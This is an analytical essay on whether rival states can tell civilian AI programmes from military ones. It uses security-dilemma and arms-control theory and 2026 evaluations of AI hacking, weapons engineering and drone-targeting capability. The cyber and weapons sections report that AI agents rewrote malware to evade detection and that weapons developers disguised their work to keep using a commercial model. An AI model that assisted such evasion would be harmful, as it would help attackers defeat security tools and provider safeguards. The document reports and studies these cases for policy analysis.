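# Whether states can tell AI built for prosperity from AI built for war

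## The claim and the ideas behind it

Governments invest in artificial intelligence for economic growth and for military strength, and they often use the same chips, engineers and models for both. Researchers in international security ask whether a state can tell from outside which aim a rival's programme serves, and how that state is likely to act if it cannot.

A state's satellites might show a very large data centre going up in a rival country, whose government announces that the site will serve drug discovery and factory automation. Analysts can estimate from the buildings and power lines roughly how much processing power, or compute, the site will hold, but the images do not show what will run there. The announcement may be true, but a government with a secret weapons programme would have good reason to make the same one. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) makes a similar point about compute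 set aside for climate modelling, which could equally run simulations for military planning. On this evidence alone, the observing state can conclude that its rival will soon have a great deal of compute, but much less about how the rival intends to use it.

A technology is *dual use* when it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology meets this definition to some degree, and they base a theory of arms control on the differences in degree. AI may be an extreme case because it appears to be what economists call a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, improves over time and is used in most of the economy. Hickey argues that foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks, are becoming a general-purpose technology. Navies soon adopted electricity too,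 and warships that had it were faster, communicated better and escaped detection more often than those without it.

### Abundance as a reason not to fight

*AI abundance* is the large rise in wealth, scientific output and productive capacity that advanced AI might bring. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that the prospect of such a rise gives rivals a reason to cooperate. "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. A Paretotopian outcome is a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

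Drexler starts from two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 per cent of the new total leaves the other worse off. If the stock grows a thousandfold, even a party left with 10 per cent is far richer than it was at the start.

He also assumes that utility, the value a party gets from its resources, rises with their logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose two states start with half a unit each. After growth of 50 per cent, an equal split adds 0.41 to each state's utility (the natural logarithm of 1.5), while a 90 per cent share adds 0.99, more than twice as much. After thousandfold growth, an equal split adds 6.91 and a 90 per cent share adds 7.50, less than a tenth more. If a state that tries for the larger share either gets it or provokes a conflict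 that wipes out its gains, then with modest growth, trying is better than accepting an equal split only if it succeeds more than 41 per cent of the time. With thousandfold growth, it has to succeed more than 92 per cent of the time, and the threshold is higher still if the conflict leaves the state poorer than it began.

The arithmetic has a weak point, which Drexler acknowledges in a footnote to his 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Under logarithmic utility, the advantage of 90 per cent over 50 per cent is 0.59 in both cases. It looks small only beside the enormous gain that both parties share, and only to someone who weighs the whole expansion as a single decision at the start. A government that experiences the same growth in many small steps faces much the same temptation as before at each one. Drexler also grants that greater wealth only partly reduces rivalry over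 status, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

The argument is least developed on security. Drexler maintains that one actor's resources need not threaten another, and that defences can be stable even between very unequal parties, but he leaves the detailed case for further work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, he writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He says lasting safety also requires confidence that defences will hold and verification that others are not preparing to strike.

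Drexler expects abundance to come from what *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. A critic could point out that this definition isn't limited to medicines or houses. A state that could design and mass-produce those at unprecedented speed might do the same with drones and missiles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers AI that packs a century of technological progress into a few years, and lists both new weapons of mass destruction and dramatic improvements in the quality of life among the possible results. In December 2024 Drexler's newsletter, *AI Prospects*, likewise treated the transformation of military and economic affairs as a single prospect. The capacity that produces abundance may therefore also cause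 fear, and that fear could grow as abundance gets closer.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists have long studied this kind of fear. In a *security dilemma*, what one state does for its own good makes another less secure, even if neither wants conflict. Herz (1950) coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He reasoned that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves. When one group does this, its neighbours become less secure and prepare for the worst, which makes the first group less secure in turn.

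The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea around the same time and called it "Hobbesian fear". In *History and Human Relations* (1951) he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming it. Herz was less pessimistic and thought adversaries could come to reinterpret behaviour they had taken for hostility. The difference matters for AI because better evidence about a rival's programme helps only leaders who can revise their view of it.

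Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the fear behind the dilemma is strong and when it is weak. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, a fleet that size threatened any state with a coast to raid, trade to interrupt or colonies to cut off.

Jervis begins with the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others may still chase the rabbit. AI abundance makes the stag bigger, which should help, since Jervis expects more cooperation when the gains from it rise and when states gain less by exploiting each other. But he thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited by others who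 arm while one holds back. Thousandfold growth does not by itself reduce the danger of exploitation, and could increase it if a rival that turned hostile had a vastly larger economy behind it.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first, the *offence-defence balance*, favours offence when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis separates cost (how many dollars of defence it takes to offset a dollar of attacking force) from timing (whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the first blow). Cost mainly affects arms races, and timing mainly affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

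The other variable is *differentiation*, which is high when the weapons and policies that protect a state do not also equip it to attack. A peaceful state can then arm without alarming anyone, and other peaceful states can recognise it by what it buys. An aggressor has to acquire attacking weapons before it can use them, which gives its neighbours warning, and states content with the existing order can agree to ban such weapons. Jervis considers this variable the more powerful of the two, because a clear difference between attacking and defending forces nearly abolishes the dilemma, while an advantage for defence only eases it.

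Together the variables yield four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attacking from defending forces** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Peaceful states can often find policies that leave all of them fairly secure. |
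| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors, and an attacker's preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by doing so. |

Jervis judges that most periods of history come closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders misread their own weapons. They expected short wars that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. He argues that if they had understood the technology, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. Leaders' beliefs about a new technology can therefore matter as much as its actual effects. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial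 Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, saw room for similar errors with AI because strategists did not know how armies would use it in battle or how powerful it would become.

Even ordinary weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops. Jervis replies that many cases are still clear enough, since a fixed fort, for example, cannot occupy a neighbour's land.

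### From offence and defence to civilian and military

A data centre is not a weapon, so an observing state must first ask whether the site has a military purpose at all. Jervis observes that a new railway or port alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose can then explain it. The same reasoning implies that an observer can infer little about the purpose of a railway with plenty of paying freight, or of a data centre with real customers in medicine and manufacturing.

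A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces in part, shows how planners may see the same project as defensive when their own side builds it and offensive when a rival does. It said that a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan would give Britain a "considerable defensive advantage" if Britain alone built one, and Russia a "considerable offensive advantage" if Russia alone did. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

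Nuclear power later made the problem more acute, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The key variable in such cases is *distinguishability*, meaning how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It plays the same role as differentiation in Jervis's theory. Jervis considers a state that wants only to defend itself, while the state in the AI case wants only to grow richer, but in both cases a state with other plans might look the same. The offence-defence balance still matters, because a wrong guess about a rival's data centre would do little harm if there were cheap and reliable defences against whatever the rival might build.

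### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the objection to Drexler's hope runs as follows:

1. Economic and military uses draw on the same AI abilities.
2. Conversion to military use is quick and cheap enough to matter.
3. Outsiders cannot see which use a state intends.
4. A benign state cannot prove its intentions.

Therefore, other states will read a rival's economic AI programme as a threat.

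Premise 1 is an empirical claim. Hickey gives plausible examples of models that could serve both civilian and military purposes. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers could analyse intelligence. These illustrations carry less weight than results from testing models on both kinds of task, or records of which models armed forces use. Whether the premise holds also depends on the form AI takes, and Drexler expects it to arrive as a wide range of services, each performing bounded tasks.

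Turning a shared ability into a usable force takes further work, and premise 2 concerns that conversion. Hickey's list of conversion costs includes researching specific military applications, joining models to military hardware, testing them in military settings and making them compatible with existing defence systems. Budgets, procurement records and the time past projects took to reach the field are all relevant evidence. Speed matters separately from expense because a slow conversion gives other states time to notice and respond. Jervis found the same benefit of warning where attacking forces are distinct from defending ones.

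The evidence on premise 3 comes from intelligence work, inspections, and past attempts, both successful and failed, to hide military research behind civilian fronts. Hickey thinks it is hard to tell civilian from military purposes by looking at data, algorithms or compute, though he considers compute the most promising of the three. He also thinks AI makes false information easier to produce but helps analysts find patterns in large bodies of data. Meserole notes that commercial markets provide information about what AI can do, and that the United States and China would lose this information if they cut their AI industries off from each other.

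Premise 4 could be false even if premise 3 were true. Outsiders who learn little from a distance might learn a good deal if a state opened its sites, let others certify its chips or gave up something that a hostile state would want to keep. Judging this premise requires technical evidence about what such certification can establish and historical evidence about how rivals have received earlier promises of restraint. No inspection can show what a later government will do. As Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state may convince everyone that it is peaceful now and still leave them worried about the next government.

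The four premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, because a state that cannot tell what its rival intends does not have to assume the worst. Jervis ties the response to how much a state stands to lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before acting because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong powers on its borders, could not. For AI, much depends on whether a military lead could become decisive before others had time to respond. The most direct evidence on the conclusion is how governments have interpreted one another's programmes. Governments may also be alarmed for a reason outside the argument. Economic growth adds to a state's latent power, the wealth, industry and skill that it could later turn into military force, so a neighbour may fear that growth even if it is certain that the data centre is working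 on medicines.

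## What makes a technology's purpose readable from outside

A government can learn about a rival's aims from what the rival builds only if a peaceful state and a hostile one would build different things. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has hostile plans. It then sees the rival build a very large data centre, which 95 per cent of benign states in the rival's position would build, and 99 per cent of hostile ones. Out of 1,000 such states, 855 of the 900 benign ones and 99 of the 100 hostile ones would build it. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the chance that a builder is hostile is therefore 99 in 954, or about 10.4 per cent, which is barely higher than the government's original estimate.

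Now suppose the rival builds a battle fleet, which only 2 per cent of benign states would do but 90 per cent of hostile ones would. Among the same 1,000 states, 18 benign and 90 hostile ones have fleets, so the estimated chance that the rival is hostile rises to 90 in 108, or about 83 per cent. Of the 892 states without a fleet, only 10 are hostile, so not building one lowers the estimate to about 1 per cent. Giving up its data centre would lower the estimate nearly as far, to about 2 per cent on these figures, but the rival would lose the medicines and factories it wanted the data centre for.

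The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that when nearly every state wants a technology, whatever its aims, seeing a rival build it neither creates suspicion nor removes suspicion that already exists. A government that saw a 50 per cent chance that its rival was hostile would be at 51 after seeing the data centre, while one that started at 10 would stay close to 10, so the two could watch the same building site for years and still disagree. To bring the warier government down from 50 per cent to 5, the rival would have to do something that benign states do 19 times as often as hostile ones.

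The initial estimate has to come from other sources, such as past wars, ideology or domestic politics. Lupovici (2021), in *The Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the Social Construction of Insecurity*, emphasises the role of language. People who describe an opponent's dual-use technology as a danger win support for measures against that opponent, whose response makes both sides feel less secure. This fits the Bayesian account quite well, since weak evidence about a rival's purpose can do little to contradict an alarming description of it.

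### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain why a fleet reveals much more about its purpose than a data centre does. They judge distinguishability by four attributes of a technology, starting with its physical characteristics. Warships differ from merchant ships in size, shape and construction material, whereas some lethal agents that also have peaceful uses are microscopic.

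The development pathway also affects how easily outsiders can tell a technology's purpose. If the civilian and military versions are made with the same equipment and methods, a state can do much of the work of developing a weapon while doing only what a civilian firm would do. Outsiders may still be able to distinguish the two by how they are deployed. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while missiles that drew on the same technology sat in underground silos at isolated sites.

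The remaining attribute is conversion speed, which connects premises 2 and 3 of the argument about AI. Quick conversion makes a civilian programme more dangerous and also leaves outsiders less to see. When the four attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them and assign a single rating, high or low.

Volpe developed this idea of distinguishability earlier, in a study of 3D printing in nuclear programmes. He thought printing could make a programme's purpose either harder or easier to read. A printer that makes many different parts from digital files gives a visitor fewer clues than a workshop full of special moulds and tools. But manufacturers already fit these machines with sensors that collect large amounts of data, and a state that shared this data could show inspectors more about its supply chain than before. The effect of a new technology may therefore depend partly on what records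 it leaves and who can see them.

The theory's other dimension is *integration*, or how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, the cost of each additional unit. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. Small drones, for instance, became cheaper through commercial competition, and armed forces and industries then found more uses for them.

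Integration matters because it determines how much an inspector would learn by accident. An inspector checking that a commercial drone factory makes no armed drones will also see how the country could expand military production in wartime. An enemy could use that knowledge to choose targets, and a competitor could copy the designs. A nuclear plant is more isolated, and a visit to one reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

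States that want to limit a technology therefore face a trade-off between detection and disclosure. They need enough information to catch cheating, but the same information may expose weaknesses that have nothing to do with the agreement. Low distinguishability increases the amount of information they need, and high integration increases the damage from providing it. Vaynman and Volpe derive four predictions for arms control:

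| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. Military and civilian versions look different, and monitoring gives away little else. | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections, but can usually tolerate them because the technology has few other uses. |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects. Inspections are risky, so states restrict them or rely on their own intelligence. | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Only close inspection could verify an agreement, and it would give away too much. |

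The predictions concern treaties, but the two dimensions also matter when a government is only trying to judge its rival's intentions. Distinguishability affects whether outsiders can see a programme's purpose (premise 3). Integration affects premise 4, because the more integrated a technology is, the more a benign state would have to give up to prove its intentions.

### The record of arms control

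Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions against 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes in total. For each episode, the researchers rated distinguishability and integration, then looked at whether states had agreed on limits, what monitoring they had accepted and what had troubled the negotiators. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

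Warships are an example of a technology that is widely used but easy to recognise. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the tonnage of each great naval power's battleships and aircraft carriers without providing for inspections, which might have revealed a good deal about other ships in the same shipyards. The treaties could do without inspections because large guns, heavy armour, advanced propulsion and the way shipyards built warships set them apart from merchant vessels. A state could disguise a warship as a merchant vessel only through substantial changes that made it worse at fighting.

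Nuclear technology is much harder to read because its enrichment plants are dual-use. In 1967 a senior American official observed that a state could often find another's nuclear facilities by its own means, but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspecting them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore depends on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept these inspections because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other military activity.

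West Germany's reaction supports this explanation. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no risk to the country's security beyond the civilian nuclear programme. They also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. Premise 3 was therefore true of nuclear technology, but premise 4 was largely false, because a state with peaceful aims could let inspectors in.

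Anti-satellite weapons show what can happen when neither solution is available. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. Spacecraft then became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

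When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle. They feared that the shuttle could attack Soviet satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By then satellites also supported ordinary military operations and a growing commercial industry. Further talks failed in 1981–82. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could "create an unacceptable risk". Talks failed again in 1987–89.

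Hostility between the superpowers cannot by itself explain these failures, although it may have added to the difficulty. The same two governments signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, and in 1987 they agreed to inspections under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles.

The history of long-range rockets comes closer to a controlled comparison because it involves one technology and the same two rivals. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight, so the Americans insisted on inspecting both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles had moved into hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The United States dropped its demand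 for inspections, and the two sides then agreed on limits.

Integration stayed low throughout, so of the theory's two dimensions only distinguishability changed. Two factors outside the theory also changed. Satellite surveillance had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces. Vaynman and Volpe respond to the surveillance explanation by citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on visible differences between the rockets. They accept that nuclear parity made an agreement more attractive, and it is difficult to say how much each cause contributed to the success.

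The study has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and made the ratings, and more than half of the episodes fall into one category, widely used technologies that are easy to distinguish. Some predictions are also loose. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections to solve the problem in some cases and not in others, so they count both the failed missile talks of 1964 and the successful nuclear treaty as strong support for the same prediction.

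The dead zone is a sharper prediction, but it rests on five episodes. States considered limits on cyber weapons, recent drones and later space technology without reaching agreement. The data set records no agreement on motor vehicles, and no sign that anyone seriously considered one. In the fifth episode, biotechnology since 1953, states agreed to a ban but never added a system for verifying it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, points out that verification talks for the biological weapons treaty also ran into disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. At least the dispute over confidentiality fits the theory, since companies that fear for their trade secrets face a disclosure problem.

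### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same knowledge might expose other weapons or commercial products. They suggest that states could try to limit behaviour, which is easier to observe, instead of capability.

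This is a forecast, and AI is not among the 24 technologies in the study. The study's rules would probably have excluded AI as a general technology, since they leave out anything that only improves other weapons, such as electricity, or that serves as a means of production. Vaynman and Volpe think most of the excluded technologies would have rated as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits any of them. But they also say states had little to gain from limiting such technologies. The lack of an electricity treaty is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals could agree to limit AI if both had strong reasons to.

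NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, similarly describes AI as a general-purpose capability and considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This is a serious objection to a treaty modelled on missile limits. It is a weaker objection to more modest efforts to learn what particular facilities are for, because those do not require counting AI systems.

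A technology can also move out of the dead zone, or some part of it may never have belonged there. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Work on superintelligence would probably look different from most civilian AI development, and no economy could depend on such a system before it existed. Both facts might help states enforce a ban on building it. They would help much less with reading a rival's purpose, because a state seeking superintelligence for economic growth and one seeking it for conquest might build very similar facilities.

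Integration depends partly on policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections, or even tracking chips, could otherwise leak secrets. A state that followed this advice would give its civilian data centres some of the isolation that made nuclear plants easier to inspect. Chips that could certify their own use without revealing the underlying data might further ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, if engineers can make them trustworthy. Distinguishability may also depend on policy, since civilian and military AI are easier to tell apart in a country that keeps its civilian and defence industries separate.

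Outsiders may not always need to look inside civilian data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states will often trust their intelligence agencies to find all of a rival's important military facilities, in which case they could leave its civilian computing alone. But it also warns that some dangerous military uses of AI may not need any facility that is easy to detect. Finding a rival's military sites would not show whether its ordinary civilian chips were also running one of these workloads.

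### Reading an AI programme at different stages

A single rating for all of AI hides differences between the parts of a programme. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, extends the theory by rating how distinguishable foundation models are at four stages: the inputs, the capabilities of the trained model, the system in which people use it, and its deployment. The ratings are his judgements, and he did not test them against observers' attempts to tell real programmes apart.

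The inputs are the hardest to read. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, data as low and compute as low to medium. An observer of a rival's compute has to find it, then work out whether it runs foundation models, whether it is training models or only running finished ones, and whether the purpose is civilian or military. Hickey considers some methods promising for the early steps, but they do not show what a model is for. When he was writing, only one company, ASML, made the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so outsiders could trace them. The heat a data centre gives off and the water and electricity it uses may also indicate that it is training a large model.

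The type of chip may also be a clue. Hickey expects equipment in the field to use older chips, since soldiers often need durability and reliability more than speed. A hall full of the newest chips is therefore unlikely to be a stock of drone parts. But it could still support military research or intelligence analysis, which do not need rugged hardware and are among the uses a worried neighbour would most want to know about.

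Training data can reveal more about a model's purpose later in training. Developers first train a foundation model on a vast and varied collection of material, which reveals little about its intended use. They then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A fine-tuning set full of satellite images of missile launchers would strongly suggest a military purpose. However, fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, so a state could create the military version late and cheaply. The finished model also fits into fairly small files that are easy to move undetected.

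At the capabilities stage, Hickey expects purposes to become harder to distinguish as models become more general, since long-term planning, for example, is useful to both businesses and militaries. A model's abilities are also uncertain. Observers can estimate a missile's range from its type, but even a model's developers have to discover many of its abilities by testing it. States usually conduct military tests in secret, so rivals see only the civilian evidence.

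States may also lose a means of reassurance as systems become more general. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but performs poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it, because it would do little against Russia's own missiles, and the United States could present it as a defence against Iran. The purpose of a system that could adapt to many kinds of missile would be less clear. But software alone cannot extend an interceptor's range, so its hardware limits would still provide some reassurance.

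Hickey accordingly rates military hardware as highly distinguishable and software as medium. The type of hardware and the way armed forces test and deploy it give observers evidence of its purpose, so he prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. But an observer who learns a programme's purpose only when the model appears in a weapon has lost much of the warning that makes a distinguishable technology valuable in Jervis's theory.

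At the deployment stage, telling civilian from military AI depends on how closely the systems resemble each other and how much progress in one carries over to the other. A drone has to navigate with a small onboard computer, while an office assistant can rely on a distant data centre, so the two may run very different models. Scientific and engineering research is harder to divide into civilian and military. A model that helps design aircraft materials might be equally useful to a civilian manufacturer and an air force.

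Hickey describes the carry-over as a conversion rate. If civilian capabilities improve by *x* per cent and military capabilities improve by *y* per cent as a result, the rate is *y/x*. He takes a rate close to 1 as a sign of low distinguishability. In July 2024 he thought the rate was low, because models were not reliable enough for many military tasks and armed forces would have to test them and retrain their staff. He also noted that AI companies earned most of their revenue from civilian customers, whereas Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, once received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA.

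He offered no measurements of the rate, and his judgement concerns models that are now more than two years old. The rate also differs slightly from visibility. If it were close to 1, every improvement in a rival's civilian AI would strengthen its armed forces by almost as much, so proof that the rival only wanted to grow richer would reassure its neighbours less.

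## How far economic and military uses draw on the same AI abilities

Since Hickey wrote *The GPT Dilemma* in 2024, governments and AI companies have tested models on hacking, targeting and drone control, and one company has published accounts of customers who used its models for weapons work. This evidence supports premise 1 more strongly in some fields than in others.

### Cyber operations

A programmer who finds a flaw in software can repair it or use it to break in. Both require skill with code, including reading it, testing it and working out how it might fail. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have to choose targets, learn how a particular network is laid out and avoid detection by its defenders.

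The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model averaged 16.

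AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results, and also that the newer Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no active defenders or defensive tools. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms and started with a foothold in the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, the kind an armed force would most want to enter.

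OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, did include well-protected software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The rating is OpenAI's own, and the company may benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But the rating also had a downside for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

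A government that builds AI for economic use may also acquire hacking ability, because models can apparently develop it without being trained specifically for it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and attributes the model's skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. When it announced the model, Anthropic (2026) likewise called it general-purpose and linked its skill at finding and exploiting flaws to its level of coding ability. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear, because *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced Astra's advances in coding and cybersecurity together, which is consistent with a common cause but does not rule out separate security training.

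The same skill has obvious economic value. TechSpot reported in June that about 150 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacking group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used less capable Claude models against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. The operators made this a military use by choosing whom to attack and what to steal.

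### Weapons engineering

Much of weapons engineering is software, simulation and paperwork, and civilian firms use commercial models for all three. The same Anthropic report covers six cases in which people used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

Four of the cases involved designing or developing weapons:

- A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three rocket and missile programmes. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong.
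- A user in China drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic believes the intended customer was the Chinese navy.
- Another user in China built software for planning attacks on radars and air defences, and partway through changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.
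- A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, worked on software for a swarm of attack drones.

In the other two cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries who could supply European goods with both civilian and military uses, and a defence writer in China used it to study foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

In all six cases, Claude mostly did the kind of office and engineering work that civilian customers also request, such as writing code, running simulations, drafting documents and criticising the drafts. The weapons developers already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic connected with the Russian drone team were used only for ordinary freelance work, and each of the procurement manager's requests looked mundane on its own.

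All of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. The company chose the cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse. It could not identify the organisation behind the torpedo proposal or verify the Russian team's claims of state funding. It also argues publicly for protecting democracies' lead in advanced chips, and findings about Chinese weapons work tend to support that policy. According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of the report, that its government wants AI to be developed for good, and that it opposes distortions and smears against the country. The reply does not confirm or rebut any particular case.

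If the account is accurate, people developing weapons found a commercial model useful enough that they disguised their work, and in several cases their location, to keep using it. Measuring how much it helped them would require comparing them with similar teams that did not have it.

### Biology and chemistry

Economic and military uses are particularly hard to separate in biology, because knowledge of how a virus harms people is useful both for stopping it and for making it worse. Anthropic describes a grant application, written with Claude's help, to study how a family of viruses evades the immune system. Anthropic judged the research equally useful for weakening such a virus and for preserving or strengthening its defences. Toxins used in medicine raise the same difficulty. Several countries investigated botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

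Work on a device for spreading a disease or toxin would be distinctively military, but researchers seldom mention one in their questions. In one of Anthropic's five biological cases, a grant application described the researchers as civilians, but the company was concerned by the content of their work and their plan to do it at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

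Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The count depends on which institutions the company included, and it counts large and small projects equally. Even so, it suggests that a connection with such a state is weak evidence of a weapons purpose.

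Anthropic could read conversations that a foreign government would probably never see, and still concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. So in biology, the evidence for premise 1 also somewhat supports premise 3. Researchers have tested in a randomised trial how much a model's advice helps someone working at a laboratory bench, but that question concerns conversion and belongs to premise 2.

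### Autonomous vehicles

A drone searching for a lost hiker and a drone hunting a soldier both have to find their way, recognise a person and keep that person in view. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave models a simple version of this task: flying a small drone around an office to find and follow a particular person. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and compared each model's results with those of software its staff had written with AI help.

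Among 15 models from three developers, newer ones generally got further. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which could match or beat the human-AI software on four of the five parts, but did so consistently on only three. It followed a person better than that software did, but could not build an accurate map of the office. In one test, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

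Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on an openly military task, writing software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Software written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80 per cent of launches and one moving at road speed in 47 per cent. The rate fell to 8 per cent when the vehicle's colours blended into the background. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them.

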